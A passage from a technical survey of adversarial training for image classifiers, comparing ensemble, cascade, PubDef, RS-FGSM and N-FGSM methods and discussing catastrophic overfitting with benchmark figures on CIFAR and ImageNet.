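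Logit pairing appeared to do much better, with 27.9% accuracy in the same test. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, repeated the evaluation on the models that Kannan and colleagues had released. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 20, the default in the released code, to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6% against targeted attacks and 0.1% against untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong answer. Logit pairing had made the loss surface around some images bumpier, so the attack needed more steps to succeed. Kannan and colleagues replied that the figures in their paper came from different, unreleased models, so the new result does not directly refute the 27.9%.

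This criticism does not affect the transfer result, because the ensemble-trained network misclassified the transferred examples whether or not the model that produced them was robust. But the criticism does weaken the case for logit pairing as a replacement.

### The bound's assumption about future attackers

The theorem behind ensemble adversarial training limits the error only against attackers who resemble those used in training. Dong and colleagues used undefended ImageNet models as the source, as in training, but changed the attack method. Kannan and colleagues changed both the source and the method. Both approaches produced a much stronger attacker.

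Tramèr and colleagues had explained this resemblance in terms of similar rankings of models, from easiest to hardest to fool. In the results of Dong and colleagues, the three ensemble-trained networks rank in the same order under all six attacks, yet the first network's error rises from 27.5% to 84.8% across these attacks. At least for these three networks, a similar ranking therefore does not prevent a new attack from being stronger against all of them.

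The same figures roughly indicate how loose the bound must be. FGSM examples from the four undefended models can approximate the training attackers, since both use a single step on undefended models. The difference between the two error rates is then 57 percentage points, so the right-hand side of the bound would have to be at least 0.57. The theorem is still valid, but its condition did not hold for attackers who appeared within two years.

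### Estimating gradients from queries

The theorem also excludes query-based attackers, who can estimate the network's gradient from its outputs. *Prior Convictions* (2018) describes how to do this when each query returns only the loss. The attacker changes one coordinate by a small amount δ and measures the effect:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{L(x+\delta e_i,\,y)-L(x,\,y)}{\delta}$$

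The vector e_i is 1 in coordinate i and 0 elsewhere. In the earlier three-pixel example, the loss was 0.513. Raising the first pixel by 0.01 lowers the loss to 0.505, so the estimated slope is about −0.80, the same as the true gradient to two decimal places.

An image with three pixels needs only a few queries, but an ImageNet classifier may take images with 299 × 299 pixels and three colour channels. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) reports that this basic method would need 536,406 queries for one gradient, two for each coordinate. A 20-step attack would need almost 11 million. The same paper notes that Chen and colleagues used fewer queries in 2017 by working on the coordinates iteratively instead of estimating the whole gradient at each step, and that their attack succeeded on ImageNet.

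An attacker who can see the class scores could, with enough queries, approximate the white-box attacks that left the ensemble-trained Inception v3 with 1.3% accuracy. Ensemble adversarial training should therefore offer little protection against such an attacker, whose main obstacle is the number of queries needed.

### Cascade adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues used fixed models without adversarial training and took only single-step examples from them. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* instead uses an adversarially trained fixed model and includes iterative examples. The change was motivated by an experiment on CIFAR-10 with ε = 16/255, in which a network with ordinary single-step adversarial training kept 55.8% accuracy on iterative examples from an undefended network, but only 28.5% on those from another adversarially trained network.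 Iterative examples transferred well between networks with the same kind of training.

In cascade adversarial training, the developer trains one network on single-step adversarial examples. They then run an iterative attack on that network and train a second network on the resulting examples, along with single-step examples from the second network's own gradients. Both networks start from the same random parameters, because this makes their adversarial perturbations more alike. The developer can also add a penalty that pulls the second network's internal representation of each adversarial image towards that of the clean image, much like logit pairing.

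The experiments compared this method with ensemble adversarial training on 110-layer ResNets. The last column shows the lowest accuracy against iterative attacks transferred from seven separately trained networks.

| Training | Iterative FGSM, own gradients, ε = 4/255 | FGSM, own gradients, ε = 16/255 | Lowest accuracy on transfer attacks, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.2% | 95.2% | 27.9% |
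| Ensemble | 21.1% | 72.9% | 54.7% |
| Cascade | 33.4% | 66.7% | 56.4% |
| Ordinary, with penalty | 20.9% | 91.6% | 39.6% |
| Ensemble, with penalty | 38.3% | 54.5% | 67.7% |
| Cascade, with penalty | 42.5% | 69.1% | 63.9% |

Ordinary adversarial training showed signs of a weakened single-step attack, with higher accuracy on FGSM examples than on clean images (92.3%) and very low accuracy on iterative ones. Cascade training improved accuracy against the iterative attack more than ensemble training did, but most of this gain disappeared against the stronger attack of Carlini and Wagner, which solves an optimisation problem for each image. In a test on 100 images with a budget of 4/255, the network with ordinary adversarial training resisted this attack on four images and the cascade-trained one on five. With the penalty, the ensemble-trained network resisted it on 16 and the cascade-trained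 one on 15.

Athalye and colleagues re-examined cascade training and could not reduce its robustness below the reported level. They pointed out that this level was already low, at 16% accuracy with ε = 0.015 (about 4/255), compared with over 70% for the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues.

Without the penalty, the cascade and ensemble networks had almost the same lowest accuracy against transfer attacks, but on examples from different sources. The ensemble-trained network had 77.9% accuracy on examples from an undefended network and did worst on examples from other ensemble-trained networks. The cascade-trained network did worst on examples from an undefended network, at 56.4%. Replacing undefended sources with a defended one in training had left it vulnerable to an attack that ensemble training handled well. The paper suggests using both kinds of source, which a later method does.

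### PubDef and the choice of source models

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) is designed to defend against one kind of attacker, who takes a publicly available model, runs a known attack on it and submits the result to the target. This attacker cannot train a model or send large numbers of queries. The operator keeps the target's parameters secret and uses other measures against query attacks, such as returning only the predicted class, limiting the number of queries and watching for suspicious ones.

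Under these rules, the attacker has a finite list of options, each a pair of source model and attack method. The defender trains one network on clean images and on examples from a selection of these pairs:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\sum_i \pi_i\,L(\theta,x^{\text{adv}}_i,y)\Big]$$

The weight πᵢ sets how much attack i counts. Choosing one attack at random for each update usually worked about as well as more complicated schemes. Unlike ensemble adversarial training, this method never uses adversarial examples generated from the network being trained. Apart from the clean images, training therefore matches the case that Tramèr and colleagues' theorem formally covers.

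In a small trial with four source models, Sitawarin and colleagues compared training one network against all four sources with training four networks, one against each source, and choosing between them at random. The single network had between 90.4% and 96.3% accuracy against each source. The random choice had an expected accuracy of 73.0% if the attacker and defender both played optimally.

Sitawarin and colleagues found that a source model's training mattered more than its architecture. They sorted public models into four groups: normally trained, trained on ℓ∞ adversarial examples, trained on ℓ2 adversarial examples, and trained to resist ordinary image corruption. They started with any normally trained model and the most robust public model from each of the other three groups, then replaced a model if transfer tests showed that another in its group was a better choice. They made no replacements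 for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet and CIFAR-100, they used only three groups because they found too few public ℓ2-trained models.

They trained only on PGD examples but tested the network against 264 attacks, using 11 attack methods on each of 24 public models. The table gives accuracy under the most damaging attack. The comparison model is the most robust adversarially trained public model of the same architecture.

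| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Clean accuracy, PubDef | Under attack, adversarial training | Under attack, PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 85.3% | 96.1% | 68.8% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 68.8% | 76.2% | 32.8% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 80.4% | 63.0% | 78.6% | 36.2% | 63.0% |

PubDef's training included only three or four of the 264 attacks. Its lowest accuracy against the other attacks was below its lowest accuracy against these few by 1.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet. The strongest attack on ImageNet combined momentum, image transformations and translation invariance, so PubDef withstood a successor of the attacks that had defeated the ensemble-trained networks. But the comparison includes no ensemble-trained network, so it does not measure how much PubDef improves on ensemble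 adversarial training.

These results also suggest that decoupling is not enough without diversity. Training on a single source already provides decoupling, but it gave far lower accuracy than training on four. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the ℓ2-trained source reduced accuracy by 28.5%, and leaving out the corruption-trained one reduced it by 31.7%. A further experiment kept the total at four by replacing the missing source with another model from a different group, and its results also supported having one source from each group. Using all 24 public models added only about one percentage point of accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy by about one point.

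Perturbations from models in the same group were more alike than those from different groups, especially in the two adversarially trained groups, where the average cosine similarities were 0.23 and 0.24. This may explain why one model could represent its whole group. It also suggests that choosing sources similar to the models an attacker is likely to use could reduce the discrepancy in the theorem.

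None of the examples depend on the network being trained, so Sitawarin and colleagues could compute them all in advance. They stored four versions of each adversarial image, made from different random starting points, to keep the network from memorising one particular perturbation. With only one version, accuracy under attack fell by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNet, so memorisation was a minor problem. By their estimate, generating the examples and training PubDef for 50 epochs takes about half as long as 50 epochs of ordinary multi-step adversarial training.

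PubDef's protection fails when its assumptions about the attacker do not hold. White-box PGD with enough steps reduces its accuracy to 0%. On CIFAR-10, Square, a query attack that uses class scores and random search, reduced accuracy to 55.2% after 100 queries and 8.8% after 1,000. Adding random noise to the inputs raised accuracy after 1,000 queries to 79.8%, but lowered clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%. PubDef also covers only ℓ∞ perturbations.

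Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could collect training data, perhaps labelling it with the target model, and train a private source model. The cascade experiments suggest this could be a serious threat, since ensemble-trained networks were most vulnerable to examples from other networks trained the same way.

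## Training with noise before a single gradient step

Ensemble adversarial training made networks more resistant to transferred examples, but attackers could still fool them by taking several steps using the networks' own gradients. Training with noise is meant to defend against these white-box attacks. The developer still uses a single-step attack, which takes little compute, but shifts each image by a random amount before computing the gradient. The first attempt, with R+FGSM, gave little robustness. Later versions used stronger noise and larger gradient steps, and one allowed training examples to exceed the perturbation budget.

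### R+FGSM and input dropout

Tramèr and colleagues trained one of their MNIST networks, architecture A, on R+FGSM examples for 100 epochs. It correctly classified over 90% of R+FGSM examples but only 18.0% of examples from PGD with 20 steps. The PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had 89.3% accuracy against a stronger version of that attack. Ordinary FGSM training alone gave architecture A 85.2% accuracy on R+FGSM examples, so high accuracy on them was weak evidence of robustness.

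They had more success with input dropout, which reduced gradient masking in one of their MNIST architectures. Dropout in the intermediate layers had no such effect. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) cite later work in which dropout on all layers did make FGSM training more stable.

### The RS-FGSM procedure

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, showed that single-step training could produce robust networks if the random start and the gradient step were both larger. Later papers call their method RS-FGSM, for "random start". It handles each batch as follows:

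1. Draw a starting change η for every coordinate, with all values from −ε to ε equally likely.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + η.
3. Move every coordinate by a further α = 1.25ε in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip each coordinate's total change to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Update the network on the resulting images and their correct labels.

The first four steps give the perturbation

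$$\delta = \Pi_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\big(\eta + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y))\big)$$

where Π stands for the clipping.

Suppose that ε is 8 brightness steps, so α is 10, and that the gradient for one pixel is positive. A start of −5 leads to +5, which is within the budget. A start of +3 leads to +13, which clipping reduces to +8. Any start above −2 ends at +8, which happens 62.5% of the time. Otherwise, the pixel ends between +2 and +8.

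If R+FGSM divides the same budget equally between its two steps, it starts at −4 or +4 and then adds 4, so the pixel ends at either 0 or +8. Wong and colleagues suspected that R+FGSM training had failed because it never included the values in between.

They tested the two differences separately on MNIST with ε = 0.3, training ten networks from different random seeds for each combination. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across the ten networks.

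| Random start | Gradient step | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 or +0.15 (R+FGSM) | 0.15 | 34.58 ± 36.06% |
| −0.15 or +0.15 | 0.30 | 26.53 ± 32.48% |
| Anywhere from −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.15 | 72.92 ± 10.40% |
| Anywhere from −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.30 | 86.21 ± 0.75% |

The uniform start made the larger difference, and the full gradient step helped only in combination with it. The standard deviation also fell sharply. With the R+FGSM start, it was so large that some networks must have had almost no robustness while others had a good deal. The 18.0% that Tramèr and colleagues reported is well within this range, so another seed might have given them a very different result.

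Anyone repeating the comparison should use the R+FGSM formula from the original paper. Wong and colleagues' appendix gives the starting change as ε/2 times a normally distributed number, whereas Tramèr and colleagues multiply ε/2 by only the sign of that number. Without the sign, about 5% of the coordinates would start outside the budget. The omission is probably a mistake, because the same appendix says the starting points lie on the surface of a hypercube, which is true only with the sign.

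### RS-FGSM on CIFAR-10

Wong and colleagues then trained an 18-layer network, PreAct ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. They attacked it with PGD-50-10, which takes 50 steps from each of 10 random starting points. They averaged the results over three seeds.

| Training attack | Start | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-50-10 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Zero | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 min |
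| FGSM | Perturbation from previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12 min |
| RS-FGSM | Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 min |
| RS-FGSM | Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 min |
| RS-FGSM | Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | – | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 min |

The idea of starting from the previous batch's perturbation came from "free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues published in 2019. This method uses each gradient both to update the network and to change the images, repeats this several times on each batch, and carries the perturbation over to the next batch. A perturbation made for one set of images should help little with another, so Wong and colleagues guessed that the method worked mainly because it started from a nonzero perturbation. The 42.37% result supports this guess. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of fast training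 methods, describes several later methods that also start from information saved earlier in training.

The recommended step size of 1.25ε, here 10/255, is only slightly below the sizes that make training fail. Robust accuracy rose as the step grew to 10/255, but networks trained with steps above 11/255 lost all of it. At 16/255, twice the budget, clipping moves every pixel to the edge of the budget wherever it started, just as FGSM does.

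Wong and colleagues describe RS-FGSM as being as effective as PGD training. Its robust accuracy of 46.06% is close to the 45.80% of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, but that network had a different architecture and was tested against a weaker attack, with 20 steps and no restarts. In the table's fairer comparison, PGD training gave 4.6 percentage points higher robust accuracy than RS-FGSM and took almost six times as long.

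### Training times and ImageNet

Two other techniques, both taken from DAWNBench, a competition for training networks quickly, also shorten training. One raises the learning rate steadily from zero to a maximum and then lowers it again, which reduces the number of epochs needed. The other does much of the arithmetic with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers.

With these techniques, RS-FGSM reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 15 epochs and 6.3 minutes, and seven-step PGD reached it in 10 epochs and 17.5 minutes. The original PGD code of Mądry and colleagues took 4,966 minutes (about 83 hours) on the same hardware. Most of the saving came from faster training methods and a different network, which made PGD training about 280 times quicker. Replacing PGD with RS-FGSM made training another 2.8 times quicker. Per epoch, RS-FGSM was 4.1 times as fast, close to the factor of four expected because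 it needs two gradient computations per batch instead of eight.

On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet and compared it with free adversarial training:

| Budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-50-10 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | RS-FGSM | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12.1 hours |
| 2/255 | Free | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.2 hours |
| 4/255 | RS-FGSM | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.1 hours |
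| 4/255 | Free | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.2 hours |

RS-FGSM and free training gave similar robustness. RS-FGSM was more than four times as fast, but its clean accuracy was 3.5 to 5 percentage points lower. Free training would have taken 38.8 hours if it had also used 16-bit arithmetic. The comparison does not include PGD training. Its perturbation budgets are also much smaller than the 16/256 used to test ensemble-trained networks. In those tests the attacker could use only transferred examples, whereas the networks trained with RS-FGSM and free training kept some accuracy when the attacker had their gradients.

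### Exact verification on MNIST

High accuracy against PGD does not prove that a network trained with a single-step attack is robust, because PGD also depends on gradients that such training may have masked. Wong and colleagues therefore checked some MNIST networks with mixed-integer linear programming, which either finds an adversarial example within the perturbation budget or proves that none exists. This method does not use gradients, so masking them cannot affect its result.

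They trained a small convolutional network with ε = 0.3, once with RS-FGSM and once with 40-step PGD:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, ε = 0.1 | Verified, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.20% | 97.66% | 96.7% | 89.90% |
| RS-FGSM | 99.20% | 97.53% | 96.8% | 88.77% |

For the RS-FGSM network, the verified accuracy at ε = 0.1 was only 0.7 percentage points below the accuracy under PGD. PGD had therefore missed very few adversarial examples, and the network's robustness was real. But ε = 0.1 is only a third of the value used in training. Verification would have taken too long at 0.3, and also for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the evidence for RS-FGSM on those datasets comes entirely from attacks.

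### Early stopping with a PGD check

The 0.00% results are cases of catastrophic overfitting, a term Wong and colleagues introduced. The collapse happened within a couple of epochs, while accuracy on FGSM examples kept improving. It affects the training images too, so a developer can detect it with little compute. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on a single batch of 128 training images. If accuracy dropped suddenly, they stopped training and kept the network from before the drop.

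This check raised the accuracy of the zero-start FGSM network from 0.00% to 38.86%, and that of the RS-FGSM network with the 16/255 step from 0.00% to 40.38%. But both networks had a clean accuracy of only about 71%, compared with more than 85% without early stopping. Judging by the training times, the first network stopped after about 19 of 30 epochs, when the learning rate was probably still too high for it to settle. Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the comparison with five seeds and early stopping for both methods. FGSM reached 36.35% and RS-FGSM 45.60%, so early stopping did not make up for the missing random start.

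RS-FGSM may need the check too if training lasts longer. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that on CIFAR-10 the random start only delayed the collapse, from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. But a network that Rice and colleagues trained with random starts never collapsed, so the outcome depends on more than the number of epochs.

Training can also continue after a collapse. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) trained a network with plain FGSM and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever catastrophic overfitting appeared. The network collapsed and recovered several times but ended up robust, even without random starts. RS-FGSM without these PGD batches collapsed after about 15,000 batches and did not recover.

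RS-FGSM works less well at larger perturbation budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to ε = 6/255 and RS-FGSM up to 9/255. At 10/255, the RS-FGSM network had 0% accuracy against PGD. Early stopping recovered some of the lost accuracy, but at 16/255 RS-FGSM reached only 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training.

### N-FGSM, with stronger noise and no clipping

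de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, proposed a version that works at larger budgets. They treat the noise as data augmentation, a random alteration of the training image before the attack begins. The attack then starts from the noisy image, so there is no need to keep the result close to the original. Their method, N-FGSM, has four steps:

1. Draw noise η for every coordinate, with all values from −k to k equally likely. The default is k = 2ε.
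2. Add it to the image to get x_aug = x + η.
3. Compute the gradient at x_aug and move every coordinate by α = ε in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Update the network on the result, without clipping it to the budget.

The training example is therefore

$$x_{\text{N-FGSM}} = x_{\text{aug}} + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_{\text{aug}}} L(\theta, x_{\text{aug}}, y)\big)$$

With ε = 8/255, the noise can change a pixel by up to 16 brightness levels, and the gradient step can change it by up to 8 more. A training image can therefore differ from the original by up to 24 levels per pixel, while the attacks used in testing can change each pixel by at most 8.

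| Method | Noise per coordinate | Gradient step | Clipping | Largest total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | None | ε | Not needed | ε |
| R+FGSM | −ε/2 or +ε/2 | ε/2 | Not needed | ε |
| RS-FGSM | From −ε to ε | 1.25ε | To ε | ε |
| N-FGSM | From −2ε to 2ε | ε | None | 3ε |

*SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, classifies RS-FGSM and N-FGSM as randomisation methods. It distinguishes them from methods that add a penalty to the loss and methods that adjust the step size during training.

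### How clipping cancels part of the gradient step

If the noise is strong, clipping can remove the adversarial part of the perturbation and leave mostly noise. Suppose ε is 8 brightness levels, the noise for one pixel is +13 and the gradient is positive. The gradient step moves the pixel to +21, and clipping brings it back to +8. Clipping the noise alone would also have given +8, so the gradient step made no difference. If the gradient were negative, the pixel would end at +5, only 3 levels below the clipped noise.

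Averaged over all possible noise values, clipping removes a quarter of a gradient step of ε when the noise is up to ε, half when it is up to 2ε, and three-quarters when it is up to 4ε. De Jorge and colleagues also found in experiments that, with clipping, stronger noise made the gradient step less effective and the trained network less robust. R+FGSM and RS-FGSM limit this loss by keeping the noise within the budget, which rules out stronger noise. N-FGSM always keeps the whole gradient step.

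One pair of their CIFAR-10 results shows the effect of clipping by itself. At ε = 8/255, RS-FGSM with noise of up to 8/255, a step of 10/255 and clipping reached 46.08% accuracy under PGD-50-10. Removing the clipping but keeping the same noise and step raised this by 3.6 points to 49.68%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 6.7 points, from 84.05% to 77.32%.

Further tests at ε = 8/255 varied the noise and the step size without clipping:

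| Largest noise | Step of 6/255 | Step of 8/255 | Step of 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 44.14% | 47.93% | 0.00% |
| 8/255 | 44.44% | 48.16% | 49.68% |
| 16/255 | 44.44% | 48.12% | 49.77% |

More noise barely changed the accuracy of networks that did not collapse, but it allowed a larger gradient step without a collapse. For example, a step of 12/255 caused a collapse when the noise was limited to 8/255. De Jorge and colleagues kept the default step at ε because larger steps reduced clean accuracy. Normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation gave almost identical results.

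### N-FGSM at different budgets

The next table gives results for PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three seeds. The first four result columns show accuracy under PGD-50-10. The last shows the accuracy of N-FGSM networks under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks.

| Budget | FGSM | RS-FGSM | N-FGSM | PGD training, 10 steps | N-FGSM under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.35% | 78.64% | 79.43% | 79.47% | 78.99% |
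| 4/255 | 67.11% | 66.12% | 67.09% | 68.29% | 66.06% |
| 6/255 | 56.33% | 54.87% | 56.62% | 58.85% | 53.94% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 46.08% | 48.12% | 51.33% | 44.36% |
| 10/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 41.56% | 45.02% | 36.73% |
| 12/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 36.43% | 39.93% | 30.45% |
| 14/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 32.11% | 36.02% | 25.08% |
| 16/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 27.67% | 32.22% | 19.00% |

N-FGSM did not collapse at any of these budgets. At the smaller ones, where plain FGSM also worked, the noise brought almost no benefit, and RS-FGSM was slightly worse than FGSM. N-FGSM networks were still less robust than PGD-trained ones, by 3.2 percentage points at 8/255 and 4.6 at 16/255. Including the network update, ten-step PGD needs 11 gradient computations per batch and N-FGSM needs two, so PGD takes 5.5 times as much computation. The tenfold difference that de Jorge and colleagues give is correct for the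 attack alone.

de Jorge and colleagues write that AutoAttack shows the same trend as PGD. It does in the sense that N-FGSM networks still avoid collapse, but the accuracies are lower, and the difference grows with the budget. At 16/255, AutoAttack reduced accuracy from 27.67% to 19.00%, so almost a third of the apparent robustness under PGD was missing. The AutoAttack results cover only CIFAR-10 and do not include PGD training. They therefore leave open how far N-FGSM is behind PGD training under this stronger test.

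The difference between the noise methods was clearer in a larger network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, WideResNet-28-10 had 0.00% accuracy after RS-FGSM training and 49.53% after N-FGSM training. The paper's main text says that RS-FGSM fails at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but in the detailed results it fails only with the larger network. The budget at which RS-FGSM fails may therefore depend on the architecture.

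de Jorge and colleagues also tested CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. These are the PGD-50-10 results for PreAct ResNet-18:

| Dataset | Budget | RS-FGSM | N-FGSM | PGD training, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 4/255 | 38.36% | 39.50% | 40.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 0.01% | 26.46% | 28.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 16/255 | 0.00% | 14.34% | 16.59% |
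| SVHN | 4/255 | 71.28% | 72.53% | 74.76% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 0.00% | 45.63% | 53.95% |
| SVHN | 12/255 | 0.00% | 26.13% | 37.65% |

On CIFAR-100, N-FGSM was about two percentage points behind PGD training at the two larger budgets. On SVHN, it was 8.3 points behind at 8/255 and 11.5 behind at 12/255, so the small gap on the CIFAR datasets does not reliably carry over to other datasets.

The default settings did not always work either. De Jorge and colleagues raised the noise to 3ε on SVHN at 12/255. For WideResNet-28-10, they used noise of 4ε on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and reduced the gradient step to 8/255 on SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255. A developer would have to test the network with a multi-step attack to find such exceptions.

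A training method can also prevent collapse without making the network as robust as possible. De Jorge and colleagues multiplied the RS-FGSM perturbation by a random fraction between 0 and 1. WideResNet-28-10 did not collapse at any budget, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 39.37%, about ten points lower than with N-FGSM.

### N-FGSM on ImageNet and in longer training

On ImageNet, N-FGSM had only a small advantage. Its accuracy under PGD-50-10 was 38.07% at 2/255, 26.28% at 4/255 and 17.12% at 6/255, compared with 36.86%, 25.12% and 16.49% for RS-FGSM. Plain FGSM was marginally better than both at 2/255, with 38.21%, but collapsed to 0.08% at 6/255. N-FGSM also used a different learning-rate schedule at the two larger budgets, which de Jorge and colleagues found by accident while debugging. They report that the same schedule did not help the other methods. All these figures are lower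 than those of Wong and colleagues, who reported 43.43% for RS-FGSM at 2/255, possibly because de Jorge and colleagues left out the stage of training on smaller images.

Other tests suggest that N-FGSM prevents collapse in more than one kind of network and norm. VGG-16, a convolutional network outside the ResNet family, had 0.07% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 10/255 after FGSM training and 38.25% after N-FGSM training. FGSM training also collapsed with large enough ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets, and N-FGSM prevented this. Those experiments trained with ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks, so they do not show that ℓ∞ training protects against attacks in the other norms.

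N-FGSM does not prevent robust overfitting, in which a network becomes less robust on new images as training continues. When de Jorge and colleagues trained for longer on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, no collapse occurred, but accuracy under PGD-50-10 fell from 48.48% at the best epoch to 36.56% at the end. The best epoch was only 0.4 points better than the 48.12% from the usual 30 epochs.

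## Why the noise helps, and when it fails

RS-FGSM and N-FGSM both add noise before the gradient step, and both can prevent catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks during single-step training. Researchers disagree about why. Wong and colleagues thought the noise made the training examples cover more of the allowed region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that it mainly makes the perturbations shorter, and de Jorge and colleagues suggested that strong noise keeps the loss surface smooth. The answer affects how much noise a developer should use and whether something else could replace it.

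### The collapse in one training run

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255 and tracked several measures on the test images. The network collapsed around epoch 23:

| Measure | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

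Before the collapse, the average loss on PGD examples was never more than 1.05 times the loss on FGSM examples, so FGSM's single step found perturbations nearly as harmful as PGD's. Afterwards, FGSM perturbations did almost no harm, while PGD fooled the network on every image.

Gradient alignment measures how far the gradient at an image agrees with the gradient at a random point nearby:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D,\;\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

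Each coordinate of η is uniformly random between −ε and ε. If the loss is linear throughout the allowed region, the gradient is the same everywhere, the alignment is 1, and FGSM finds the exact worst case. If the alignment is near 0, the gradient at the image is almost no help in predicting the gradient a short distance away.

With a single pixel, the alignment between two gradients is 1 if they have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs. In the earlier one-pixel example, the slope is positive at the original image but negative at about 69% of the points between −1 and 1. The average alignment is therefore 0.31 − 0.69, or about −0.4, and FGSM moves in the wrong direction.

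The directions of the FGSM and PGD perturbations also stopped matching when the network collapsed. Tramèr and colleagues had seen the same mismatch in their adversarially trained ImageNet network. They attributed it to a degenerate minimum where the attack is weak and the network is not robust. In the CIFAR-10 run, the network went from having useful gradients to this state within one epoch.

FGSM training works at first because untrained networks have well-aligned gradients. The alignment of PreAct ResNet-18 was 0.85 before training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also proved that for a one-layer convolutional network with random initial weights and very many filters and image patches, the alignment is at least 0.5, whatever the value of ε.

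Such a small network can still collapse later. In one with four filters, trained at ε = 10/255, a filter turned into an edge detector, which amplifies small random differences between neighbouring pixels. On a clean image, this filter's outputs were mostly negative, and the network sets negative outputs to zero. A little noise made nearly half of the outputs positive, and these then contributed to the gradient. Removing the filter raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, its level before the collapse. The researchers could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

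### Coverage of the allowed region

For an image with two pixels, the allowed changes form a square. FGSM changes each pixel by exactly ε, so it always lands on a corner. RS-FGSM also reaches points along the edges and inside the square. Wong and colleagues suggested that this variety prevents the collapse.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the idea by restricting PGD training to the corners. They ran a ten-step attack, moved every coordinate of the perturbation to −ε or +ε, and trained on the result. Over five seeds on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the networks reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. FGSM training, which also uses only corners, ended at 0.00%. Training only on corners can therefore make a network robust, as long as the corners are well chosen.

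They concluded that the diversity of the examples is not crucial. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because perturbations that all lie on corners can still point in many different directions. PGD also recomputes the gradient after each step, so it may work without the variety that helps a single-step attack.

De Jorge and colleagues measured this variety by counting how many independent directions account for 90% of the variation in an image's perturbations over several epochs. Before any collapse, N-FGSM had the highest count, followed by PGD, RS-FGSM and FGSM. The last two are also the methods that collapse. After they collapsed, their counts rose well above those of the other two because their perturbations had become erratic, so a high count alone doesn't indicate a good attack.

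### Shorter perturbations

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed that the random start helps by reducing the average (ℓ2) length of the perturbation. FGSM treats the loss as linear, and the error of this approximation grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's length, so the approximation should be more accurate for shorter perturbations.

Plain FGSM changes each of the d coordinates by ε, which gives a length of √d·ε. For RS-FGSM with a gradient step of α, where α is at most 2ε, they derived the following limit (their Lemma 1):

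$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\delta\|_2\big]\;\le\;\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}}$$

With the recommended step of α = 1.25ε, the expression under the second root is (−0.326 + 0.781 + 0.333)ε² = 0.789ε². Its square root is about 0.89ε, so at ε = 8/255 the average change is the same size as moving every pixel by about 7/255. The limit is very close to the true average when there are many coordinates.

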